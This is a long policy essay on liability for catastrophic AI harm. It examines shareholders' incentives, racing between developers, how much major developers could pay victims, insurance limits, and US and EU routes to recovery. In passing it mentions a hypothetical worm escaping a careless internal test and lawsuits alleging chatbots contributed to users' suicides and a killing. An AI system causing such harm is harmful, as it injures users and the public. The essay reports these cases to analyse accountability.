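This argument applies better to a startup trying to become a frontier developer than to today's largest developers. A fund whose early shares have risen a hundredfold already has a very large gain that it could lose. Similarly, an option to buy a $5 million house for $500,000 is almost like owning the house, so its holder gains little from uncertainty. But the shareholders in the $1,000 billion example were in this position too, and they still preferred speed. The problem can therefore arise without a venture investor's appetite for risk, though that appetite can make it worse.

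A broadly diversified fund may instead prefer caution. It has less reason than most investors to worry about the failure of any one company, but a disaster on this scale would also damage its other holdings. Suppose the fund owns 1% of the developer and 1% of every other company. On average, the fast release adds $192 million to its stake in the developer, but it also costs the fund 1% of whatever part of the $89.2 billion average uncovered loss falls on other companies. If that part is more than about 22%, the fund does better with caution. It might still prefer speed if most of the harm consisted of deaths, injuries and damaged homes, because those losses wouldn't reduce its returns. So even if the option account describes the fund's shares in the developer well, it may be a poor guide to the fund's overall interest.

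Staff paid in shares have a lot to gain, but many, like the founders, cannot spread their risk. Suppose an engineer's only wealth is company shares that would be worth $5 million after the cautious release. The fast release would make them worth about 2.9% more, but with a 1% chance of making them worthless. Many people would turn that down even though it pays more on average, and the engineer might also lose their job. Staff who have already sold enough shares to be comfortable have less reason to worry. Those who hold share options instead of shares can gain from a rise in the price without having invested their own money.

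This account fits cloud and chip suppliers least well. *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* (Weiss, 2026) explains that large technology companies often invest in AI startups to get early access to technology and talent, or to build a market for their own products. Suppose a supplier owns 10% of the developer in the example, and the fast release adds about $1.9 billion on average to the value of its stake. If that release also led the developer to buy another $10 billion of computing from the supplier, at a 30% profit margin, the supplier would earn $3 billion and keep it even if the developer later collapsed. The supplier's main interest is therefore in how much computing the developer buys, and it would be just as happy with a cautious plan that used the same amount, for instance because the developer ran far more tests.

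These differences affect whether capping investors' profits would make them more careful. OpenAI's early structure capped what its investors and employees could earn. If a similar cap limited the shareholders in the example to $1,050 billion, the fast release would be worth only $1,039.5 billion to them on average, and they would choose caution. Weiss doubts that caps work this well in practice, because a cap on share profits doesn't affect a supplier that invests to increase its sales, and other owners can take their profits through business deals with the company. Weiss also argues that investors with capped profits have less reason to give up money today for larger gains later, which may include the gains from higher safety standards.

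### The race between developers

The argument so far assumes that a developer loses nothing to rivals by taking its time. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, argues that being first to market with a very capable general-purpose model may bring a disproportionate share of customers, easier access to capital and perhaps even geopolitical power. A developer that moves computing power and money from capabilities to safety may lose these advantages to a faster competitor. Friedman calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company cuts corners because it cannot trust the others, even if all of them would prefer to slow down. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise warns that delaying a release for further testing risks losing customers to less cautious competitors.

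The race widens the gap between the owners' limit and society's. Suppose that by releasing first, the developer in the example would also win customers worth $50 billion who would otherwise go to a rival. The fast release would then add $130 billion to the developer's value, and its shareholders would prefer the fast release at any risk below about 7.1%. Society's limit would still be 0.3%, because one company or the other would get those customers anyway.

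Friedman quotes Elon Musk, who runs the developer xAI, as saying that fear of making "Terminator real" slowed his work on AI and humanoid robots until he concluded that "it's happening whether I do it or not". Whether this is a good argument depends on the kind of danger. If a disaster will happen as soon as anyone builds a certain kind of system, one company's restraint may only delay it. But if each company's release carries its own risk, such as a worm escaping from a careless test, a second fast release roughly doubles the danger.

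Limited experimental evidence suggests that people behave this way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of participants choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. An unsafe choice moved a player 1.5 steps forward instead of one and paid more immediately, but raised the chance of a setback if that player won or tied the race. The researchers set out to test whether raising the maximum chance of a setback from 60% to 90%, or people's general attitude to risk, affected how often they chose the unsafe option. Neither made a significant difference. In a further analysis of 338 participants, people were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so, and players who were behind chose it more often than those who were ahead. The researchers looked for these patterns only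 after their original predictions had failed, and the players risked only their own winnings. Still, the results raise the possibility that, while a rival is pulling ahead, making owners bear more of the loss would change their behaviour less than the arithmetic suggests.

### Racing when everyone could lose

Economists have also modelled races in which a disaster would leave every competitor with nothing. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes an early model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman in which each team can improve its chance of winning by cutting safety, which encourages the others to cut theirs. The winner's level of safety then determines the chance of disaster.

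Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates two reasons why companies in such a race go too fast. A company that speeds up improves its own chance of a commercial prize, and it also adds to a danger that its rivals share. Gan measures the danger as a monthly rate of catastrophe, added up over the whole period of development. In a race between N similar companies, each will accept another month of delay only if that month lowers the total by at least

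Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

r is the monthly discount rate, which measures how much the company loses by waiting for its profits. π is the prize's share of the industry's value, and κ measures how much an earlier arrival improves a company's chance of winning the prize. If the companies agreed on a common pace to maximise their joint profits, they would accept the delay if it lowered the total by at least r. With three companies and Gan's figures, the threshold is about 0.083 in the race and 0.0025 under the agreement. Most of the difference comes from the prize, and the rest from each company ignoring the danger to the other two.

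In Gan's main scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 75% if companies race and 6% at the common pace. Gan assumes the 75%, taking it from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The chance would fall to 12% if speed no longer helped a company win the prize, and to 33% if the contest remained but each company counted all the danger that its own research added. Because Gan chose the parameter κ to make the model produce a fast race, these figures cannot establish how much of the actual hurry comes from competition. They do show how competition and uncounted danger multiply each other, since a company that counts only a third of the danger will take more risk for the same prize.

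Gan also considers the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI. Gan concludes that better safety work could lower the risk, but that each company would still gain as much from speeding up.

The heads of two leading developers have said they would prefer a slower pace if they could rely on their rivals to slow down too. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would support a pause if every competitor joined it, and he answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) uses this exchange to introduce a model of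 two companies that can each stop developing for good. When the danger is low compared with the profit from going further, each company wants to continue whatever the other does. When the danger is high, each wants to stop, but only if the other stops too. If each can see immediately when the other stops, both eventually stop, though never earlier than a company without competitors would. If they find out too slowly, both may continue until there is a disaster.

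A shared danger can make competitors more careful, but many of the disasters that a court could deal with wouldn't be shared. If a worm from one developer did $10 trillion in harm, that developer would fail and its rivals might take over its customers. Even if a disaster ended the whole industry, its owners could lose no more than the industry was worth to them. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds that two racing companies will hold back only if the danger to their own profits is high enough. The paper assumes that a disaster costs the companies nothing except those profits, and notes that companies would find it easier to slow down together if they also counted the losses to society.

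## How do developers' resources compare with the harm they could cause?

The largest invented company in the examples so far was worth $1,000 billion, and investors now value several real developers at more than that. The table gives the value of six developers, and the cash they held or had recently raised, at the dates shown.

| Developer | Market value or latest valuation | Cash, or money recently raised |
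|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | about $1,500 billion at its offer price, November 2026 | about $250 billion, November 2026 |
| OpenAI | $1,250 billion sought from private investors, late 2026 | $110 billion of new investment, 2026 |
| SpaceX, which owns xAI | $1,770 billion at its listing, June 2026 | $86 billion raised in the listing |
| Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind | about $3,800 billion, end of 2025 | $127 billion, end of 2025 |
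| Meta | about $1,700 billion, end of 2025 | $82 billion, end of 2025 |
| Zhipu, a Chinese developer that publishes its models' weights | about $6.6 billion at its offer price, January 2026 | about $0.56 billion raised in the listing |

SpaceX's valuation comes from Oreskovic (2026), *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, and the amount it raised comes from Deutscher (2026), *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO*. Alphabet's and Meta's cash figures come from their 2025 annual results, and Zhipu's figures come from its Hong Kong listing.

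Of the American companies that do little besides build frontier models, only Anthropic has listed its shares on a stock exchange, which required it to publish detailed accounts. Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that investors had bought 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, or about $93.5 billion. Seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26 billion of non-voting shares at the same price, bringing the total to $119.5 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). Existing shareholders sold a small part of the shares in the public offering, so Anthropic itself received about $91.6 billion from it before fees, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Anthropic halka arz sürecinin tamamlandığını bildirdi* (2026), plus the $26 billion. It already had $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz's reading of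 its October filing in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). Together these come to almost $250 billion, minus fees and whatever the company has spent since.

The developers' earnings differ even more than their cash. Alphabet made a profit of $132 billion in 2025 and Meta made $60 billion, mostly from advertising. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of $567 million. (Its net loss was $23.3 billion, but nearly all of this was an accounting charge because its convertible notes rose in value along with the company.) OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion in its latest quarter and an operating loss 24 times Anthropic's, or nearly $14 billion, though according to EconoTimes the two companies' accounts are not fully comparable. Alphabet and Meta can therefore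 add to their resources every year, while OpenAI is using up its own.

### Why market value is not a fund for victims

Anthropic's market value is about six times its cash. Most of the difference is investors' estimate of its future profits, which can change quickly. In the week to 1 December, the share price rose from roughly $82 to above $110. The $1.5 trillion valuation implies about 18 billion shares, so the rise added around $500 billion to the company's value without giving Anthropic any more money to compensate victims.

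Reported valuations of Anthropic differ. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (Inquisitr, 2026) gives a fully diluted valuation of $1.5 trillion, which includes shares that staff and others have a right to acquire but do not yet hold. *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) gives $1.3 trillion at a higher share price, $97, presumably because it leaves these shares out.

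A disaster would destroy much of this value. Customers would leave, governments might order the company to withdraw its models, and investors would expect years of lawsuits. The company could not cover the damages by selling new shares, as a healthy company could. Suppose the surviving business is worth $400 billion and the company owes $600 billion in damages. If investors put in another $50 billion, all of it would go to the victims, and the company would still owe $150 billion more than it had. Nobody would buy shares on those terms. The victims could still take over the business through a bankruptcy court, as the victims of Johns-Manville did through their trust, but the disaster would already have reduced its value.

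They would also have to share what was left with other creditors. Anthropic has promised to spend $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). About $447.5 billion falls due by the end of 2030, including $69.8 billion in the twelve months from September 2026, and almost all the rest falls due between 2031 and 2045. Around $213.8 billion of the total is under arrangements that Anthropic has a right to end or that depend on conditions not yet met. Some of the long-term contracts are "take-or-pay", so Anthropic has to pay for computing even if it doesn't use it. It expects to pay another $150 billion to $175 billion under contracts that set no fixed amount.

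Anthropic will get computing in return for these commitments and hopes to earn more from it than it costs, so they aren't ordinary debts. While customers stay, revenue at the latest quarterly rate would be about $68 billion a year, close to the first year's payments. If a disaster drove the customers away, Anthropic would have to make the payments from its cash. If it then went bankrupt and abandoned its contracts, the suppliers could claim their losses alongside the victims. The suppliers would normally have to limit those losses by renting the capacity to someone else, but that would be difficult if the disaster had frightened customers away from AI in general.

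Suppose Anthropic caused $125 billion of harm and then failed, still holding its $250 billion in cash but owing suppliers $200 billion. It would owe $325 billion in total and could pay about 77 cents on the dollar. The victims would receive about $96 billion, leaving $29 billion of their losses uncompensated, even though the company's cash was twice the harm it had caused.

Some of these suppliers are also shareholders. Leases with Google and the chip company Broadcom account for nearly a third of the commitments, and Deutscher reports that deals with Amazon, Oracle and SpaceX are worth more than $100 billion each. Amazon and Google would probably get nothing as shareholders, but as suppliers they would share the money with the victims.

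Victims may not find much equipment to sell either. Anthropic relies heavily on rented computing. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, describes one case in which a separate company bought Google's chips with about $35 billion of borrowed money and leases them to Anthropic. A court could not sell those chips to pay Anthropic's victims because they belong to the separate company. OpenAI buys more of its chips and servers outright, which might leave its victims better off, unless lenders have security over the equipment or the disaster has made AI chips hard to sell.

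Customers could also be creditors. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic has agreed to indemnities (promises to cover other parties' losses) with no upper limit. If a disaster led to claims under those promises, their holders would compete with injured strangers for the same money.

### What insurance adds

Liability insurance would add very little to what a developer could pay after a disaster, although it should be the one source of money left untouched, since another company holds it. Anthropic told investors that its present policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI incidents (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). Its policies did not fully cover even its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to Sellers. The *Financial Times*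 reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new kinds of AI risk, though one of the newspaper's sources thought the true figure was much lower.

Developers might not be able to buy more insurance. In its prospectus for potential shareholders, Anthropic warns that any single insurer, or even "the insurance industry in the aggregate", may lack the capacity to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Anthropic also doubts whether insurers have the expertise, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). The company wants to sell shares, so it has no reason to exaggerate this problem, although it does have a legal reason to mention every risk it can think of.

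Easterbrook and Fischel hoped that insurance would protect strangers whom a company harmed but could not compensate. A developer with $250 billion in cash could probably pay more than any insurer would agree to cover, so insurance can't be relied on to provide that protection when the largest developers cause the harm.

### Three estimates of ability to pay

How much victims could collect depends mainly on how much of the business survives. The table gives three estimates for three quite different developers.

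In the most generous case, half of the developer's market value survives and all of it goes to the victims. In the second, the business becomes worthless and the victims receive all its cash. In the third, they receive only half the cash, because the rest goes to lawyers, suppliers and lenders and covers running costs before the victims are paid. That split is plausible because large lawsuits take years, and one year of Anthropic's computing commitments would use up more than a quarter of its cash if its revenue stopped. None of the estimates includes insurance.

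| Developer | Half the market value | All the cash | Half the cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $750 billion | $250 billion | $125 billion |
| Alphabet | $1,900 billion | $127 billion | $63 billion |
| Zhipu | $3.3 billion | $0.56 billion | $0.28 billion |

The generous estimate seems about right for Alphabet. People would probably keep using Google Search after a disaster caused by one of Alphabet's models, so the company could pay far more than its cash holdings by selling, borrowing against or handing over a very profitable business. This assumes that the parent company owes the damages, which is a legal question.

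Anthropic sells little besides AI models, so the estimates based on cash are more realistic for it. The same is true of OpenAI, which has larger losses and probably less to spare. For SpaceX and Meta, realistic estimates fall somewhere in between, because their rocket, satellite and social network businesses don't depend on customers trusting their AI models.

These estimates will also soon be out of date. Before its listing, Anthropic had about half as much cash as it has now, and it raised the new money largely to spend on computing. If that spending is profitable, the company will be able to pay much more in damages in a few years. If not, the cash will be gone and the company will still be bound by its contracts with suppliers.

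### How much of each disaster could they pay for?

California's frontier AI law, passed in 2025, gives a useful lower limit for catastrophic harm. It counts an incident as catastrophic if it causes more than $1 billion in property damage, or kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. For larger disasters, Friedman cites estimates of $125 billion for the damage from Hurricane Katrina in 2005 and $16 trillion for the cost of Covid-19 to the United States. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers, who made the Covid estimate in 2020, attributed about half of it to lost economic output and the rest to death and illness.

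Comparing deaths with these sums requires a dollar value for each life. American government agencies use the value of a statistical life, which they estimate from what people will pay to avoid small risks. The Department of Transportation's figure for 2024 was $13.7 million. That is what 100,000 people would pay in total if each paid $137 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, which would prevent one death on average. At that value, a million deaths would be a loss of $13.7 trillion.

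The next table shows how much of each harm the three developers could pay for. Each range runs from the estimate based on half their cash to the estimate based on half their market value.

| Harm | Anthropic | Alphabet | Zhipu |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion (California's threshold) | all | all | 28% to all |
| $125 billion (Hurricane Katrina) | all | 51% to all | 0.2% to 2.6% |
| $1 trillion | 13% to 75% | 6% to all | at most 0.3% |
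| $13.7 trillion (a million deaths) | 0.9% to 5.5% | 0.5% to 14% | almost nothing |
| $16 trillion (Covid-19 in the United States) | 0.8% to 4.7% | 0.4% to 12% | almost nothing |

A large developer could pay for a $1 billion disaster without much difficulty. Anthropic's copyright settlement was bigger than that, and the company went on to raise record sums from investors. It could probably pay for a disaster on the scale of Hurricane Katrina too. In October 2025, Friedman doubted that any AI company could. That was already too pessimistic about Alphabet, and since Anthropic's listing it has been too pessimistic about Anthropic as well, at least while the company still has the money. But Katrina's damage would come to about $200 billion at today's prices, which doesn't leave a very comfortable margin. As the example with the suppliers showed, victims may also not be fully compensated even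 when the company has enough cash to cover the harm.

For harms of this size, victims of a large developer are more likely to go uncompensated because they lose in court than because the developer can't pay. This is reassuring about near misses and most accidents so far, but it doesn't apply to small developers. Zhipu might be unable to pay for even a $1 billion disaster, and the harm a model can do doesn't depend on how much money its developer has. If someone uses a small company's published model to attack a power grid, the victims may recover almost nothing.

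If the harm reached $1 trillion, a company like Anthropic could no longer pay in full. If only its cash survived, $750 billion of the victims' losses would go uncompensated. But its shareholders would lose up to $1.5 trillion, more than the harm itself. In Shavell's model, owners with that much at stake would have enough reason to pay for an efficient level of care, even though the victims would go mostly unpaid. This holds only if the disaster would destroy the business. If hackers used a model to do $1 trillion of damage, and the developer persuaded its customers that it wasn't to blame, its shareholders might lose very little.

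If a disaster caused $13.7 trillion or $16 trillion in harm, what victims could recover and what owners could lose would both fall far short of it. Anthropic's entire market value equals about 9% of $16 trillion. The five American companies in the first table were worth about $10 trillion combined, so even if a court could seize all five at full value, more than a third of the $16 trillion would remain unpaid.

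Courts would probably award less than $13.7 trillion for a million deaths, because damages for a death usually depend on things like lost earnings rather than the government's value of a statistical life. The fund Congress set up for victims of the September 11 attacks paid an average of about $2 million per death. At that rate, a million deaths would still come to about $2 trillion, eight times Anthropic's cash. Lower awards would also make the uncovered loss look smaller, even though the harm would be the same.

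### Disasters that no court would deal with

In its prospectus, Anthropic warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that systems acting on their own could cause large-scale harm. Nolan reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. Friedman cites a 2023 survey of more than 2,500 AI experts, whose median estimate of the chance of an extinction-level disaster was 5%.

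Nobody could sue after a disaster like that, and one that killed fewer people but brought down governments or the banking system might also make lawsuits impossible. A company with $10 billion and one with $10 trillion would then both pay nothing, so being able to pay more would not make a developer more careful to avoid such disasters.

The risk has a cost even if the disaster never happens, and the value of a statistical life gives a rough estimate of it. On the government's figures, a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing everyone in the United States costs each person about $1,370. For 340 million people that is about $466 billion, nearly twice Anthropic's cash, and that chance is a thousand times lower than the bottom of Amodei's range. The total leaves out people in other countries and people not yet born. People generally cannot claim damages just for being exposed to a danger, so no developer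 would have to pay any of this cost. The same calculation would also credit a developer with the lives its models save, which could be very many if AI speeds up medical research.

### What Anthropic tells its investors

Anthropic has been unusually frank about these dangers. About 30% of its IPO filing discusses risk, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026). The filing covers rogue AI agents, job losses, concentration of power, and the possibility that the company could lose business by delaying a model for safety reasons.

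Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University's Fletcher School, objects that all these harms appear in the prospectus only as possible costs to Anthropic. The prospectus leaves out the harm Anthropic's products could do to everyone else, and the possibility that shareholders might one day have to pay for that too.

This is true, but to be expected of a prospectus. Chakravorti traces the modern prospectus back to the railway manias, when investors needed to know what could go wrong with their money, and American securities law still has that purpose. The criticism has more force because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which has duties to people other than its shareholders. The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says the company must balance its stockholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of people its conduct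 materially affects. Delaware law also requires it to report periodically on how it has served those people. Chakravorti finds that Anthropic's reports so far describe its efforts more than their results, and proposes that it publish a second document, a "Public Risk Statement".

The proposed statement would have to explain who checks the AI's work and whether they have the time and authority to overrule it. The proposal draws on a register of 103 AI risks that Chakravorti compiled with the charity Oxfam, recording who bore each harm. The cases include a person in the Netherlands whom a fraud algorithm wrongly flagged, a Polish doctor whose skills declined through reliance on AI, and a Kenyan worker required to label disturbing material. These harms are real, and a prospectus may well overlook them, but a company of Anthropic's size could afford to compensate people for them. The gap Chakravorti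 describes is far wider for a catastrophe.

The warning that no insurer may be able to cover a catastrophe is probably the best example. It tells an investor that a share bought for $83 could become worthless, and the investor can decide whether the possible profit is worth the risk. For someone who lives near a power station that an AI system might disable, it means that nobody may be able to pay for the damage, and they have no share to sell. A public statement would be more useful to that person if it said how much insurance the company has, how much cash it could pay out after a disaster, and how much harm would exhaust both.

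## From whom can victims recover under present law?

American law treats each company in a group as a separate legal person, liable only for its own wrongs. The company with the money may therefore not be the one that owes the damages, although the estimates of what victims could collect assumed it would be. After an AI disaster, victims would sue the developer first. They would then look for a parent company, business partner or executive who had also done something wrong. As a last resort, they would ask a court to make the shareholders pay.

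### The developer

To win a negligence claim, a victim has to show that the developer owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused an injury that the law compensates. A product liability claim depends instead on a defect in a product's design or warnings. Victims can plead both. *Carrier v. OpenAI* (2026), a suit in a San Francisco court over the death of Alice Carrier, combines negligence with strict product liability, wrongful death and a claim under California's unfair competition law.

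It is too early to say how often such claims succeed. Ramakrishnan notes that courts have only begun to decide the first large batch of suits about general-purpose models. In one early case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to bring product liability claims against the maker of a chatbot over her son's suicide. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any jury heard the evidence.

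Product liability developed around goods that companies sell, and Ramakrishnan sees limits to its scope when a developer publishes a model's weights or uses the model only in-house. The worm in the earlier example escaped during an internal test, so its victims might have to rely on negligence claims.

In negligence cases, courts generally award damages for physical injury and damaged property but not for purely financial losses. Suppose that $40 billion of the worm's $100 billion in damage was to machines, and $60 billion was lost business at companies whose machines were fine but whose suppliers or banks had stopped working. A court might well reject the $60 billion. If the developer has only $8 billion for its unsecured creditors, that ruling would hardly change what it pays, since fewer victims would share roughly the same money. But a developer with $250 billion in cash would save the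 full $60 billion. Ramakrishnan would extend the duty of care to financial and emotional injuries when a model behaves much as a serious human wrongdoer would.

European law gives individuals a somewhat better chance of recovering from a developer. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have let courts order developers to disclose evidence and, in some cases, let them presume that a careless act had caused the harm. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Victims can still use each country's tort law and a new Product Liability Directive, which covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. This directive counts software as a product, doesn't require proof of carelessness and has its own rules to help victims with evidence. It also stops countries from capping a producer's total liability for injuries,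 which Germany had capped at €85 million. But only individuals can claim under it, for injuries and for damage to private property or data, so a hospital or factory would have to use national law. The directive also doesn't change shareholders' limited liability.

### Parents and partners

A parent company isn't liable just because it owns the developer. In the leading case, *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court held that a parent is directly liable under the federal clean-up law if it manages or directs the operations that cause the pollution. Choosing the subsidiary's directors, watching its results and supervising its budget are normal for an owner and don't make the parent liable. Courts presume that someone who works for both companies was acting for the subsidiary when making its decisions.

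In some states, a parent company can be liable for injuries that result from cutting its subsidiary's budget. *Forsythe v. Clark USA* (2007) arose from an oil refinery fire that killed two workers. The Supreme Court of Illinois held that a parent could be liable if it imposed a budget strategy through its own specific directions, disregarded the subsidiary's interests and could have foreseen the injuries. A parent that told its AI subsidiary to skip a particular round of testing to meet a launch date might be liable on the same basis.

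The rule matters less for Google because Google LLC, the Alphabet subsidiary that provides Gemini to American users, also runs the search and advertising business. Victims with a claim against Google LLC could therefore reach most of Alphabet's earnings without showing that Alphabet itself did anything wrong. This supports the higher estimate of what Alphabet could pay, unless the group moves its AI work into a separate company. If xAI stays a separate subsidiary, its victims would need a claim against SpaceX itself to reach the rocket and satellite businesses.

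A business partner is also liable only for its own conduct, such as carelessness in work it took on or knowingly giving substantial help to someone else's wrong. Selling ordinary services is usually not enough. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court held that social media companies had not aided a terrorist attack just by letting the group behind it use their platforms like anyone else. The case concerned a federal antiterrorism statute, but the Court drew on general tort principles, and a cloud company that only rented out computers would rely on the same reasoning.

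Fortune (2025) reports that the estate of Suzanne Adams, a Connecticut woman whose son killed her, has sued OpenAI and also accuses Microsoft of agreeing to the launch of a riskier ChatGPT model in 2024, even though it knew that OpenAI had cut the safety tests short. If the estate can prove this, Microsoft's position as an investor won't protect it, because the claim concerns Microsoft's own decision. The judge in *Garcia* let similar claims against Google go forward, on allegations that it had helped to build the chatbot's technology and knew of the dangers. Google joined the settlement, so that ruling shows only that such a claim can survive an early attempt to dismiss it.

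Victims may be able to recover far more from a developer's partner than the partner's share of the blame. Under California law, each defendant at fault for an injury can owe all of the victim's economic losses, such as medical bills and lost earnings, but only its own share of the damages for pain and grief. Suppose a jury finds a bankrupt developer 95% responsible for $100 billion in economic losses and a rich partner 5% responsible. The victims could collect the entire $100 billion from the partner. Recovery is more limited in other states, such as Texas, where a defendant generally has to be more than 50% responsible before it can owe the whole amount.

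### Executives

A chief executive who takes part in a tort is liable for it alongside the company. The leading California case, *Frances T. v. Village Green Owners Association* (1986), involved a woman who put up extra lights outside her flat after a burglary. The directors of her owners' association ordered her to disconnect them, and an intruder attacked her that night. The state's supreme court allowed her to sue the directors personally because they allegedly knew of the danger and made it worse. It held that a director can be liable for authorising or taking part in wrongful conduct, or for carelessly failing to deal with a hazard under their control.

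Several of the suits against OpenAI try to apply this rule to its chief executive, Sam Altman. The Adams suit alleges that he "personally overrode safety objections and rushed the product to market", according to Fortune. *Carrier v. OpenAI* also names him, as does the *First Amended Complaint* of Matthew and Maria Raine, whose son Adam died by suicide. An April 2026 ruling in a related federal suit concerned whether that case should give way to the one in state court, Courthouse News reports, and did not resolve any of these allegations.

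There seem to be no good figures on how often victims win against executives. Even a successful claim may add little to what victims can recover from the company. Delaware law allows a company to reimburse an executive who acted in good faith, so if the company is solvent, its own money may pay the award. If the company has collapsed, its promise to reimburse is nearly worthless, but so are the executive's shares in it. An executive with $5 billion in savings besides those shares could cover 0.5% of $1 trillion in harm. Insurance for directors and officers probably wouldn't add much, because it usually excludes claims for bodily injury and property damage.

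Personal liability may do more to deter harm than to compensate victims. Someone who could lose their house has a reason to listen to safety staff, which a diversified shareholder lacks. The rule also gives executives a reason to avoid safety decisions, although *Frances T.* limits this by extending liability to failure to act on a known hazard.

### Reaching the shareholders

Shareholders can also be liable for wrongs in which they took part. To make them pay simply as owners, victims have to persuade a court to disregard the company's separate existence, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil. California courts consider whether the company and its owner are so closely mixed that they are not really separate, and whether treating them as separate would lead to an unjust result. The victims' case is stronger if the owner mixed personal and company money, ignored corporate formalities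 or gave the company too little capital.

Delaware courts are stricter. They require fraud or a similar injustice that comes from misuse of the company form itself, so leaving victims unpaid isn't enough. This matters because most leading American developers or their parents have used Delaware companies, and many courts apply the law of the state where a company is incorporated, even if the victim lives elsewhere.

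*Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966) shows how far owners can limit their liability by dividing a business into small companies. A taxi hit a pedestrian in New York. The taxi's owner held his fleet through ten companies, each with two cabs and the $10,000 of insurance that the law required. The state's highest court held that the pedestrian couldn't sue the owner personally on those facts. The court said it was up to the legislature to fix the insurance requirement if it was too low.

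In *Piercing the Corporate Veil* (1991), Thompson examined about 1,600 decisions and found that courts pierced the veil in around 40% of them. The rate was 42% in contract cases and 31% in tort cases, which is odd because a lender can protect itself with a personal guarantee and a pedestrian can't. In a larger set of 2,908 decisions running up to 2006, the rate in tort cases was about 53%. John Matheson, a law professor, looked only at attempts to reach a parent company and found that about one in five succeeded.

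These figures are a poor guide to whether a court would pierce the veil of a frontier developer. They cover only disputes that ended in a written decision, so they leave out weak claims that nobody brought and strong ones that settled. Most of the companies had very few owners, and Thompson found no case in which a court pierced the veil of a publicly traded company. The grounds for piercing also matter more than the average rate. In about three-quarters of roughly 300 recent decisions that allowed piercing, the court could have found from the facts that owners had deceived creditors or improperly taken assets out of the company.

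It is also hard to predict whether a court will pierce the corporate veil. In *Humans, Machines, and the Corporate Veil*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Barnard and Oh describe using a language model and other software to classify thousands of piercing decisions. They found that a company's capital and its compliance with corporate formalities matter, as lawyers have traditionally believed, but that combinations of facts matter more than any single factor.

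On all these tests Anthropic's shareholders look very safe. The company keeps audited accounts, has about $250 billion in cash and has thousands of owners, most of whom have no say in what it does. Google and Amazon hold large stakes, but their shares carry no votes. The founders who control the company are more exposed, but they would also have to have abused the company form in some way. Piercing is a more realistic threat to a parent that puts a dangerous project into a subsidiary with almost no money and then ignores the legal separation between them. *Walkovszky* suggests that a parent that respects the separation might be safe too.

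Public benefit corporation status doesn't help victims recover. Anthropic and OpenAI's main operating company both have it, so their directors must consider the people the company affects. But under Delaware law, this requirement doesn't create a duty to those people. Only shareholders can sue to enforce it, and in a listed company they need to own 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At $83 a share, that is about 24,000 shares in Anthropic. Any money a shareholder won by suing on the company's behalf would go to the company, not to the victims. The status does make it easier for directors to defend an expensive decision to delay a release.

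### What happens in a bankruptcy

In a real bankruptcy, other claims besides the bank's would be paid before those of the worm's victims. These include the costs of the bankruptcy itself, such as lawyers' fees and, if the business keeps running, its operating expenses, followed by certain wages and taxes. The victims and the suppliers would then share what is left.

Congress has made an exception for people injured by a drunk driver, giving them priority over ordinary unsecured creditors if the driver goes bankrupt. People injured by a company's product have no such priority, though the exception shows that Congress could create one. In a liquidation, their claims for compensation do rank ahead of government fines and punitive damages, so these penalties wouldn't reduce the money available to pay for injuries.

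Suppliers' claims would compete especially strongly with victims' claims at a company with hundreds of billions of dollars in computing commitments. For most long property leases, bankruptcy law caps a landlord's claim for a broken lease at between one and three years' rent, but it has no such cap for contracts to rent computing power. A court can move a supplier's claim behind the victims' if the supplier behaved badly, but it won't do so merely because the supplier is also a shareholder.

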